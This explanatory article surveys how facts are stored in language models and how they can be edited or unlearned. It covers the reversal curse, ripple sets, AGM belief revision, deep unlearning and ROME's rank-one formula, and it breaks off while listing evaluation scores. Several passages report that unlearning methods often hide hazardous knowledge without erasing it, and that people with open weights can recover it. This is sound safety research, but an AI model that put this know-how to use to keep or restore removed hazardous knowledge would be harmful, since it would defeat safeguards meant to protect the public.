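# Retracting a fact from a language model: editing, unlearning, ripple effects and proof of removal

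## How a language model stores a fact and what it means to take one back

Retracting a fact from a language model means changing the model so that it no longer stores a particular claim. People want this when the claim is false or outdated, exposes someone's private life, or would help somebody build a weapon. Researchers take two approaches. Knowledge editing changes what a trained model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning trains the model further to remove chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data. Both are harder than deleting a line from a database, because a language model doesn't store each fact as a separate entry.

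### Weights, tokens and training

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that processes text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. To produce an answer, the software picks a probable next token, appends it to the text and repeats. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers for every token and outputs a revised list. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they exist only while the model processes a text. The numbers that determine how each layer revises its input are called weights, or parameters. A model has billions of weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next and store everything the model retains from training.

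In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Finetuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of helpful answers. A model can state facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because doing so helped it predict text, and nobody enters those facts separately at any stage.

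### Testing whether a model knows a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). They can test a model for this fact by asking "Which club does Messi play for?" and grading its free-form answer. A single answer is weak evidence because the output varies with the wording of the question and the random choice of tokens, so careful studies ask many times and in several wordings.

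Multiple choice is easier to mark. With four options, a model that stores none of the tested facts scores about 25% by guessing, so 25% is the baseline for judging a result. A score far below 25% is suspicious, because a model has to encode the right answers in some form to avoid them so reliably.

A finer method looks at probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn such scores into a definition of knowledge. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and compute

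K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A K of 1 means that the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

Researchers can also compute the score from a model's activations, using a linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained to read off what the activations encode, here whether a proposed answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues compared such a probe with output probabilities on about 1,700 questions, using three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The probe detected more knowledge than the output probabilities did in every model. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A probe shows only that the information is present in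 the activations, not that the model uses it when writing, but its presence is already a problem for anyone who wants the fact removed.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap without examining the models' internals. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models encoded but could not recall directly. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro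 encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. So when a model fails to answer a question about an obscure person, the fact may well still be in the weights.

### Why there is no single record to delete

Models learn to use a fact from many statements of it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, finetuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

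Linear probes showed why. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, a probe could not predict a person's employer until just before the biography named it, so the model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than the person. When it had trained on varied biographies of each person, the probe could predict nearly all the person's details as soon as the name appeared. The same sentence can therefore change the weights in quite different ways, depending on what else the model trained on.

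A model's recall of a fact also depends on the order in which training presented it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. When the description came before the name ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, prompting with the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one. With real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify him as her son. Models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt,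 so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights.

Next-token prediction trains a model only to predict later words from earlier ones. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on the forward relation alone leaves the weights needed for the reverse relation at zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because word frequencies are so uneven that most facts remain rare however much text one collects. They propose training on reversed text as well.

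Researchers disagree about how much of the reversal curse remains. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse, and that reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. I think this conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence.

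A multiple-choice question includes the missing name among its options, so the model can check each option in the direction it learned. Wikipedia facts also tend to appear on the web in both orders, unlike the facts about the invented celebrities.

The reversal curse still appears under controlled conditions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) again found close to 0% reverse recall after ordinary next-token training. Training the model to predict the first-named entity as well raised this to 45% on invented celebrities. Even then, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish the shift between them from a shift to an unrelated fact. The model seems to store the two directions separately, although a linear probe cannot rule out a more complicated link. Changing the answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's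 mother?" may therefore leave the answer to "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" unchanged.

Finally, a model stores many facts in the same weights. Much of its factual recall happens in its MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), blocks of weights inside each layer that some editing methods treat as a table of keys and values. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which one neuron stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them can encode the fact. Real models pack facts more densely and, according to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), store them at close to the highest rate that information theory allows.

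A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles, so if a network represents six features in it, some must overlap. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) found such overlap between facts in every layer of every model they examined, with less of it in larger models. In their account, editing one fact also changes others, in proportion to how much they overlap with it.

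This account has critics. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks do not pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily and that most neurons make sense on their own. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, lend this some support, finding that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" in two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the name of the evangelist who wrote the fourth Gospel. That is a sensible job for a neuron, but altering it to change one of those facts could still disturb the other.

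### Four things that "taking it back" can mean

Suppose a model has learned from a club newsletter that Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill Lane.

Replacement swaps the old claim for a new one. The model now gives Anna's address as "4 Quay Street" and, if the replacement is thorough enough, also uses Quay Street when a user asks for directions to her house. The weights may still contain traces of the old address on Mill Lane.

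Retracting a fact to "I don't know" removes it without putting another in its place. If a user then asks the model to plan a delivery round that includes Anna, it requests her address, as it would for a stranger.

Suppression makes the model decline to give the address, but its weights still encode it. Given the same delivery request, the model might still send the van to Mill Lane, and it might fill in the address on a half-finished letterhead with Anna's name on it. A single question may not be enough to distinguish suppression from a real "I don't know".

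Erasure removes the information from the weights, so that recovering the address takes at least as much work as teaching it to the model from scratch. Showing this requires tests well beyond asking the model questions.

Erasing a fact from a model does not guarantee that the model will never output it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model may generate a particular phone number even after a developer has removed every training text that contained it, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers. Similarly, a model trained on the addresses of the rest of the Berg family might still produce Mill Lane by inference. Suppressing a fact does not guarantee that it has been erased either, since the information can remain in the weights and appear in later outputs.

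The research literature does not use these words consistently. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that papers apply "unlearning" to refusals, edits, output filters and actual deletion alike. They would reserve the term for one guarantee. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F:

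Dist(unlearned model, model retrained without F) ≤ τ,

where Dist measures the difference between the two distributions of possible models, or of their behaviour, and τ is the tolerance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, likewise puts equivalence to a retrained model at the top of a three-step ladder, with suppression at the bottom and a weakened internal trace in between.

This standard applies to data rather than facts, and a model can learn the same fact from more than one source. If Anna's address is also in an online phone book, a model retrained without the newsletter will still store it. The unlearning has succeeded by Yoon and colleagues' definition, but it hasn't helped Anna.

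### Which outcome suits which claim

A falsehood should be replaced with the truth or, if the truth is unavailable, with "I don't know". Erasing it would be the wrong aim. If Anna never lived in Mill Lane but people keep repeating the rumour that she did, a useful model should recognise the rumour and reject it, and a model with no trace of the rumour cannot do that. Suppressing the falsehood is even worse, because the model may keep reasoning from a claim it no longer states.

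An outdated fact needs to be replaced with a new one that has a date attached. Anna has moved, but the model should still answer that she lived in Mill Lane when asked about last year.

Replacing private data with false data can cause new harm. If a model gives an invented address for Anna, her visitors could end up at somebody else's home. She would want the model at least to answer "I don't know", and the word "delete" suggests erasure. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but Bogen and colleagues note that how it applies to trained models is still debated. If the model runs only on a company's servers, reliable suppression may prevent most of the exposure. Yoon and colleagues, though strict about terms, accept that not disclosing something is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs.

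Removal has to meet the highest standard when the knowledge is hazardous, because some users will try to recover it. Suppression can help while the developer controls access to the model. Once people can download the weights, they can inspect the activations or finetune the model themselves, so the knowledge has to be erased. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a model has lost knowledge just because its outputs don't reveal it. The model's final stage, which turns activations into words, can make the output almost uninformative about a topic, but the earlier layers determine how much information the activations contain. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

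The same score can therefore mean success for one purpose and failure for another. Many benchmarks count a method as successful when the model stops giving the old answer, so a model would pass whether it answers "4 Quay Street", refuses to answer or no longer stores her address. If Anna has moved to Quay Street, only the model that gives her new address has been updated correctly. If she is hiding from someone who has a copy of the weights, only a model that stores neither address protects her.

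## Deciding which other claims must change and which must stay

If Anna has moved from Mill Lane to Quay Street, her postcode has probably changed, but her date of birth has not. Testing whether a model has learned about the move requires first listing some claims that should change and some that should stay. Part of the list follows logically from the move. The rest depends on knowledge of the world, and sometimes on a choice by whoever writes the list.

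### The ripple set of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the claims that should change. They treat a model's knowledge as a collection K of fact triples (e, r, o). An edit δ swaps one object for another:

δ: (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

The ripple set R(δ) consists of the triples that the model must then inject, modify or delete so that K matches the world after the edit. The severity of the edit is the size of this set, |R(δ)|. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe, because it also changes the country where the Colosseum stands and the language that Romans speak. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts. Edits to famous subjects tend to be more severe, since the model has learned more facts about those subjects.

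Take an invented family. Ana (no relation to Anna Berg) and her brother Dan are the children of Emil and Bea, a baker. Bea has a sister, Ida. Cleo, a pilot, has a son called Felix, whose father is not Emil. Ana founded a small publisher, Lark Books, and writes novels as A. M. Holt. The edit changes Ana's mother from Bea to Cleo. Leaving out more distant relatives, its ripple set has eight triples:

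- inject (Cleo, child, Ana), (Ana, half-brother, Felix) and (Felix, half-sister, Ana);
- modify the relation between Ana and Dan from full to half-siblings, once in each direction;
- delete (Bea, child, Ana), (Ana, aunt, Ida) and (Ida, niece, Ana).

The list of facts to check for a real subject could be almost endless, so Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. Four of their six criteria cover changes that should happen, and the other two cover facts that should survive.

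| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | In Ana's family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the edit by a rule change with it | Cleo's children include Ana, and Bea's do not |
| Compositionality I | A question that passes through the edited fact to a fact about the new object gets the new answer | The profession of Ana's mother changes from baker to pilot |
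| Compositionality II | A question that reaches the edited fact from a different subject gets the new answer | The mother of the founder of Lark Books changes from Bea to Cleo |
| Subject aliasing | The edit also holds under the subject's other names | A. M. Holt's mother is Cleo |
| Preservation | Where a relation allows several objects, adding one leaves the others in place | Felix is still Cleo's child |
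| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edited relation stay the same | Ana's date of birth and her father stay the same |

The two compositionality criteria test chains of relations. If r is "mother" and r′ is "profession", then r ∘ r′ is "profession of mother". The edit should change (Ana, r ∘ r′, baker) to (Ana, r ∘ r′, pilot). The preservation criterion doesn't apply to the edit itself, because Ana has only one mother in this example, but it does apply to the implied change in Cleo's list of children.

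Cohen and colleagues wrote down by hand which relations depend on which, so that they could generate tests automatically. Their list for "mother" includes sibling, brother, sister, aunt and uncle. They treat any relation not on the list as unaffected, a convention that can be wrong. For example, giving Ana a different mother might well change her citizenship. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, also does not check that distant facts stay the same, such as the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France.

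The specification also has to record why the fact is changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) distinguishes revision, where someone learns more about an unchanged world, from updating, where the world has changed. Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. You can conclude that there is no magazine if you learn that there is a book, but not if you learn that somebody has since put a book there. Attaching a date to every claim distinguishes the two cases. If a clerk recorded the wrong mother, Ana was never Bea's daughter, but if Cleo adopted Ana last year, Bea was her mother until then and Dan is still her full brother by birth.

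### Retracting a claim without replacing it

Now suppose that the only record of Ana's birth turns out to be a forgery, and nobody knows who her mother is. The model should stop holding that Ana's mother is Bea, without coming to hold that she is not. Deleting (Ana, mother, Bea) is not enough. The triple (Bea, child, Ana) makes the same claim in the other direction, so it has to go too. The model may also hold two further claims:

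- Dan's mother is Bea.
- Ana and Dan are full siblings.

Together these imply that Ana's mother is Bea, so a model that keeps both can infer the claim it was supposed to lose. It must drop one of them, and logic does not determine which. Dropping the first removes a fact about Dan, who has nothing to do with the forgery. Dropping the second removes a fact about both Ana and Dan, although the model could keep the weaker claim that they share a father.

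The standard theory of such changes dates from 1985, when Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became known as the AGM model. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that already contains everything that follows from them. Three operations change the set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows.
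- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Retraction to "I don't know" is a contraction, and replacement is a revision. The usual way to define revision combines the other two operations, with ¬p standing for the denial of p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

So every replacement includes a retraction. Before adding "Ana's mother is Cleo", one has to remove whatever implies that Cleo is not her mother, and again decide what to change about Dan. He could remain Bea's son and become Ana's half-brother, as in the ripple set above, or remain her full brother and become Cleo's son too. Cohen and colleagues also settle this by convention, since they derive Ana's siblings from her new mother and do not test who Dan's mother is.

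In the AGM model, the goal is minimal change, which means giving up as little as possible. To contract K by p, one finds the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Some of these keep the claim about Dan's mother and others keep the claim about full siblings. A selection function picks the best subsets, and the result is what those subsets have in common. If the function ranks the two claims equally, both are given up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that general laws outlast single facts. That explains why nobody would accommodate the claim about Cleo by giving up the rule that a child has one birth mother, but it gives little help in choosing between two ordinary facts about Dan.

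The most disputed part of the theory is the recovery postulate:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The recovery postulate requires that restoring a removed belief also restores everything lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Recovery would bring back the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, even though their only source was the novel. A model that obeyed this postulate would be a poor result for someone removing hazardous knowledge, because re-teaching it one general claim could restore the details that were removed with it.

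One way to avoid recovery is to use a belief base, which contains only the beliefs a person holds independently. Derived beliefs are then dropped when the beliefs that support them are dropped. Suppose Abe believes that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will back it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They agree on both points until they learn that the party is against the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Two language models could likewise give the same answers before an edit and correctly give different ones after it. Nobody has a list of the facts a model holds independently, so a tester who sets one correct answer for every model is guessing which facts those are.

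Minimal change also protects conclusions that have another source of support. If Ana's parents, Bea and Emil, are both Danish, then retracting the claim that Bea is her mother should not change Ana's citizenship. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this kind of case on ten open-weight models by retracting information in the prompt. In their simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Every model chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority and asked again. When a different candidate had the highest score, the models answered correctly 93.1% of the time. When the same candidate had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, accuracy was 46.7%. Brief written reasoning raised this to 74.5%. The models often abandoned a conclusion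 after losing one reason for it, even though another reason still supported it. A specification that lists only the claims that should change would miss this error.

### Degrees of belief

The AGM model treats a belief as either held or not held, but many consequences of an edit are only probable. Suppose an edit removes the fact that Bea is Ana's mother but leaves the facts that Ida is Ana's aunt and that Ida's only sibling is Bea. The remaining facts don't prove that Bea is Ana's mother, because Ida could be an aunt by marriage, but they are enough for a good guess. A specification that blocks only strict deductions would still allow that guess.

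Bayesian theories handle such cases by giving every claim a probability between 0 and 1. When someone learns s, the new probability of any other claim x is

P_new(x) = P(s and x) / P(s).

If we know the earlier probabilities, we can use this formula to calculate how much learning that Ana's mother is a pilot should raise the probability that Ana grew up near an airport.

Bayes' rule suits replacement better than retraction. Learning s by this rule raises its probability to 1 and lowers that of its denial to 0, and no further use of the rule can change either value. The rule therefore has no direct counterpart to contraction. Using a probability threshold to decide which claims a model holds also causes trouble. Suppose a model counts as holding any claim to which it gives a probability above 0.95. It can give two claims a probability of 0.96 each and their conjunction only 0.94, so it counts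 as holding each claim but not their conjunction.

### How much an edit leaves open

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers have not specified the task well enough to say what a correctly edited model should do. The paper lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what a one-sentence edit leaves unspecified.

An edit can be consistent with many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. Philosophers have proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but in many cases nobody can say which that is. This especially affects retractions, because saying that a claim is false usually leaves many alternatives. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be no right answer to where he or she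 lived instead.

Editing datasets also contain requests such as "The Space Needle is in London" with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, although a sensible reader would want to know who was making the claim. The right response also depends on the model's background beliefs, as it did for Abe and Bob. Even experts may disagree about the probabilities. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much.

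Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model trained on many people's writing may imitate different authors in different contexts, which makes it unclear whose belief an edit has changed. If a model is more like a database, the people who maintain it are responsible for keeping its contents consistent. Hase and colleagues still think that editing is worthwhile and that researchers should start with cases where the correct answer is known.

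To build such a case, they trained a small model of 83 million parameters from scratch on an artificial corpus with 100,000 true facts based on the public database Wikidata. Some facts made others likely; for example, a person's place of study affected their probable occupation. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus and used it to calculate what a rational reader should believe after each edit, given a stated weight of evidence. They then edited the language model with LoRA, which finetunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, and compared it with the Bayesian model on 5,000 test cases.

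Across all the edits, accuracy on the edited sentence rose from 96% to 100%. Accuracy on a possible downstream fact about the same person fell from 93% to 76%, while accuracy on facts about other people hardly changed. For the edits that changed the Bayesian model's answer to the downstream question, accuracy on the edited sentence reached 100%, but accuracy on the downstream fact fell from 97% to 1%. In one example, the edit gave a woman a different university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model did not make this change, nor did it come to accept the sentence stating that the new claim "is true".

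The 1% result is less bad than it looks because the subset contains only cases where the old answer has become wrong, so a model that never changes its downstream answers would score close to zero. The result shows that the edit hardly spread, not that it scrambled the model's knowledge. The model was also tiny, and its probabilities for logically related sentences were already inconsistent before the edit. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. Their test matters here mainly as an example of a complete specification, which includes known dependencies between facts, a stated weight of evidence, and a target probability for each related claim. Nobody has all three for facts about the real world.

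### Removing enough facts to block deduction

Updating a fact means working forward from a claim to its consequences. Removing one for good means working backward to the claims that support it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call the second task deep unlearning. Let K be the facts a model holds, U the facts that an unlearning method removes, and k the target. The method has deeply unlearned k if

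k ∉ closure(K without U),

where the closure contains every fact that one can deduce from the remaining ones using a given set of rules. If the target itself is gone but one can still deduce it, the unlearning is superficial.

Removing everything would satisfy this definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set, a set of facts U* that blocks the deduction but would fail to do so if it were any smaller. There is usually more than one. To retract Ana's mother, one minimal set contains the claim about Dan's mother and another contains the claim about full siblings. The researchers score a method on two measures:

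- recall = the share of U* that the method removed, using whichever minimal set it came closest to removing in full;
- accuracy = the share of all facts outside U* that the model kept.

They built a dataset of 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of kinship, and finetuned four models on it. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. They then tried to remove 55 family facts one at a time, using four common unlearning methods. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make a chosen text less probable, gave the best result at high recall. On Llama 2 7B, it kept 77% of the other facts once recall passed 0.8, which is a heavy loss for removing a single family relationship. The same method could remove the target alone without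 much damage.

A recall of 0.8 is also a more lenient standard than it sounds. Removing a minimal set blocks the deduction only if every member is removed, so a method that removes four-fifths of one and nothing else leaves the target deducible. Only a recall of 1 guarantees that the deduction is blocked.

These were small models finetuned on invented facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried deep unlearning on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts about Harry Potter characters that the models had already learned. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from the fact that they have the same parents. Wang and colleagues searched each model for such supporting paths and gave each path the confidence of its least certain fact. They count unlearning as successful if the confidence of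 the target fact and of every path is at or below a chosen threshold.

They compared three choices of what to remove: the target alone, the target with all its supporting facts, or the target with a minimum cut. The minimum cut is the set of supporting facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal breaks every known supporting path, so it tends to include the facts in which the model has the least confidence. The figures below are for gradient ascent on Gemma. The first column measures how far the supporting paths weakened, where 1 means that all of them broke. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

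| What the researchers removed | Weakening of supporting paths | Nearby facts unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Removing all the support severely damaged the model, while the minimum cut did little extra damage but left many paths partly intact. The trade-off was milder on Qwen, where the cut weakened the paths by 0.93, but scores on nearby facts still fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The method also can break only the paths it finds. As the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average weakening on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and Wang and colleagues suspect that undiscovered paths contributed to the drop.

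Cutting the least firmly held facts is a reasonable way to limit damage, but it is the wrong rule for correcting a falsehood. If "Ana's mother is Bea" is false, at least one of the claims that together imply it must also be false, and the model may hold that claim very firmly. Somebody has to find and correct any false ones. If the target is true and the aim is to hide it, all its supporting claims may be true, in which case removing any of them removes accurate information. Deep unlearning also covers only the rules and facts in the specification. A user who already knows that Dan's mother is Bea can put that in the prompt and complete the deduction. For hazardous knowledge, the supporting facts may include ordinary textbook science, which few developers would agree to remove.

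### A checklist for the specification

Before changing the model, the person responsible should write down:

- **The claim.** State it as a triple, with the subject's other names and the dates for which it holds. Record whether it was always wrong or has stopped being true.
- **The outcome.** Choose replacement, "I don't know", suppression or erasure.
- **What must change.** List the triples to inject, modify and delete, the rules that produce them, and how many steps from the edit the list extends.
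- **What could restore the claim.** For a retraction without a replacement, list the known combinations of facts that imply the claim or make it very likely. Choose which member of each combination goes, and give the reason.
- **What must stay.** Include other objects of the same relation, unrelated facts about the subject, conclusions with independent support, and a sample of distant facts.
- **What is open.** Mark the questions to which the edit gives no single right answer. Accept a range of answers to them or leave them out of the score.
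- **The pass mark.** Set a threshold for each list separately, so that a high score for facts that stayed the same cannot hide a failure to change the others.

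## Rewriting one fact directly in the weights

Locate-and-edit methods find the layers thought to store a fact and use a formula to rewrite some of the weights in those layers. They need no new training documents, and an edit takes a few seconds. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Several later methods adapt its formula.

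### Locating a fact with causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that a model relies on to recall a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and ran it in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing the words "Space Needle". The model lost track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" fell.
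3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, then let the model compute the rest.

If restoring one activation recovers much of the lost probability, that activation carries information about the fact. The measure is

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. When the researchers froze the MLPs in their corrupted state, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped.

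They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers add what the model knows about a subject at the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it to answer.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear step, turns an activation into a list of numbers called a key. The second, W, multiplies the key k to produce a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the activation. In ROME's account, the key represents the subject and the value represents its properties. W can store many such pairs. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are their values, W is the matrix that brings WK as close as possible to V.

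ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v for the key k and otherwise keeps W′K as close as possible to V. The solution is

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

- W is the old matrix and W′ the edited one.
- k is the key for the subject of the edit.
- v is the value that the layer should return for k after the edit.
- Wk is the value it returns now, so v − Wk is the change needed.
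- C = KKᵀ measures how heavily keys in ordinary text use each direction, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is therefore a single number, while L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, a column times a row, is a matrix the same size as W. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, which gives the method its name.

To find k, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random prefixes and averages the keys at the last token of the name. To find v, it uses gradient descent, the stepwise adjustment also used in training, to search for a value that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object, say "Paris" for the Space Needle. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The formula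 then uses k and v to change the weights.

The model processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of the name can't depend on the rest of the question. The layer therefore returns the same v for questions about the Space Needle's city, height and architect. That one value has to supply the new city and preserve everything else the layer contributed about the building.

### A worked example

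Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The layer then returns every key unchanged. We want it to return v = (0, 1) for the key k = (1, 0) instead.

v − Wk = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

C⁻¹k = (1, 0) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1, so L = (−1, 1)

The matrix L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

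| Key | Value before | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar subject | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1), a subject with no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the edit changes Ana's mother from Bea to Cleo, and Ana's key is (1, 0). The key (0.8, 0.6) could belong to another novelist whose name produces similar activations. Her value moves 80% as far as Ana's, although the edit wasn't meant to affect her. The key (0, 1) could belong to Cleo. The model should now list Ana among Cleo's children, but a prompt that begins with Cleo's name produces Cleo's key, for which the layer returns the same value as before.

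The same formula explains both failures. For any key q, the edit changes the layer's output by

s × (v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The number s measures how much q overlaps with k, after allowing for C. It does not depend on whether the facts are logically related, so an edit can change an unrelated fact whose key is similar and fail to update a direct consequence whose key is different.

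C reduces leakage to keys that are common in the sample, but it can increase leakage to rare ones. The identity matrix corresponds to a sample containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If the sample also contains (0.8, 0.6) nine times, C has rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24), and s for the similar subject falls from 0.8 to 0.19. But s for the key (0, 1) is now −1.02, so its value moves from (0, 1) to about (1.02, −0.02). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid such collisions, but it also stores far more facts.

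### The usual scores

Researchers usually report three scores for an edit. Suppose that the edit moves Paris from France to Italy.

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for the edit, such as "Paris is located in".
- **Paraphrase**, or generalization, applies the same test to rewordings, such as "Paris is situated in".
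- **Specificity** checks similar subjects that share the old object. For "Marseille is located in", France should still be more probable than Italy.

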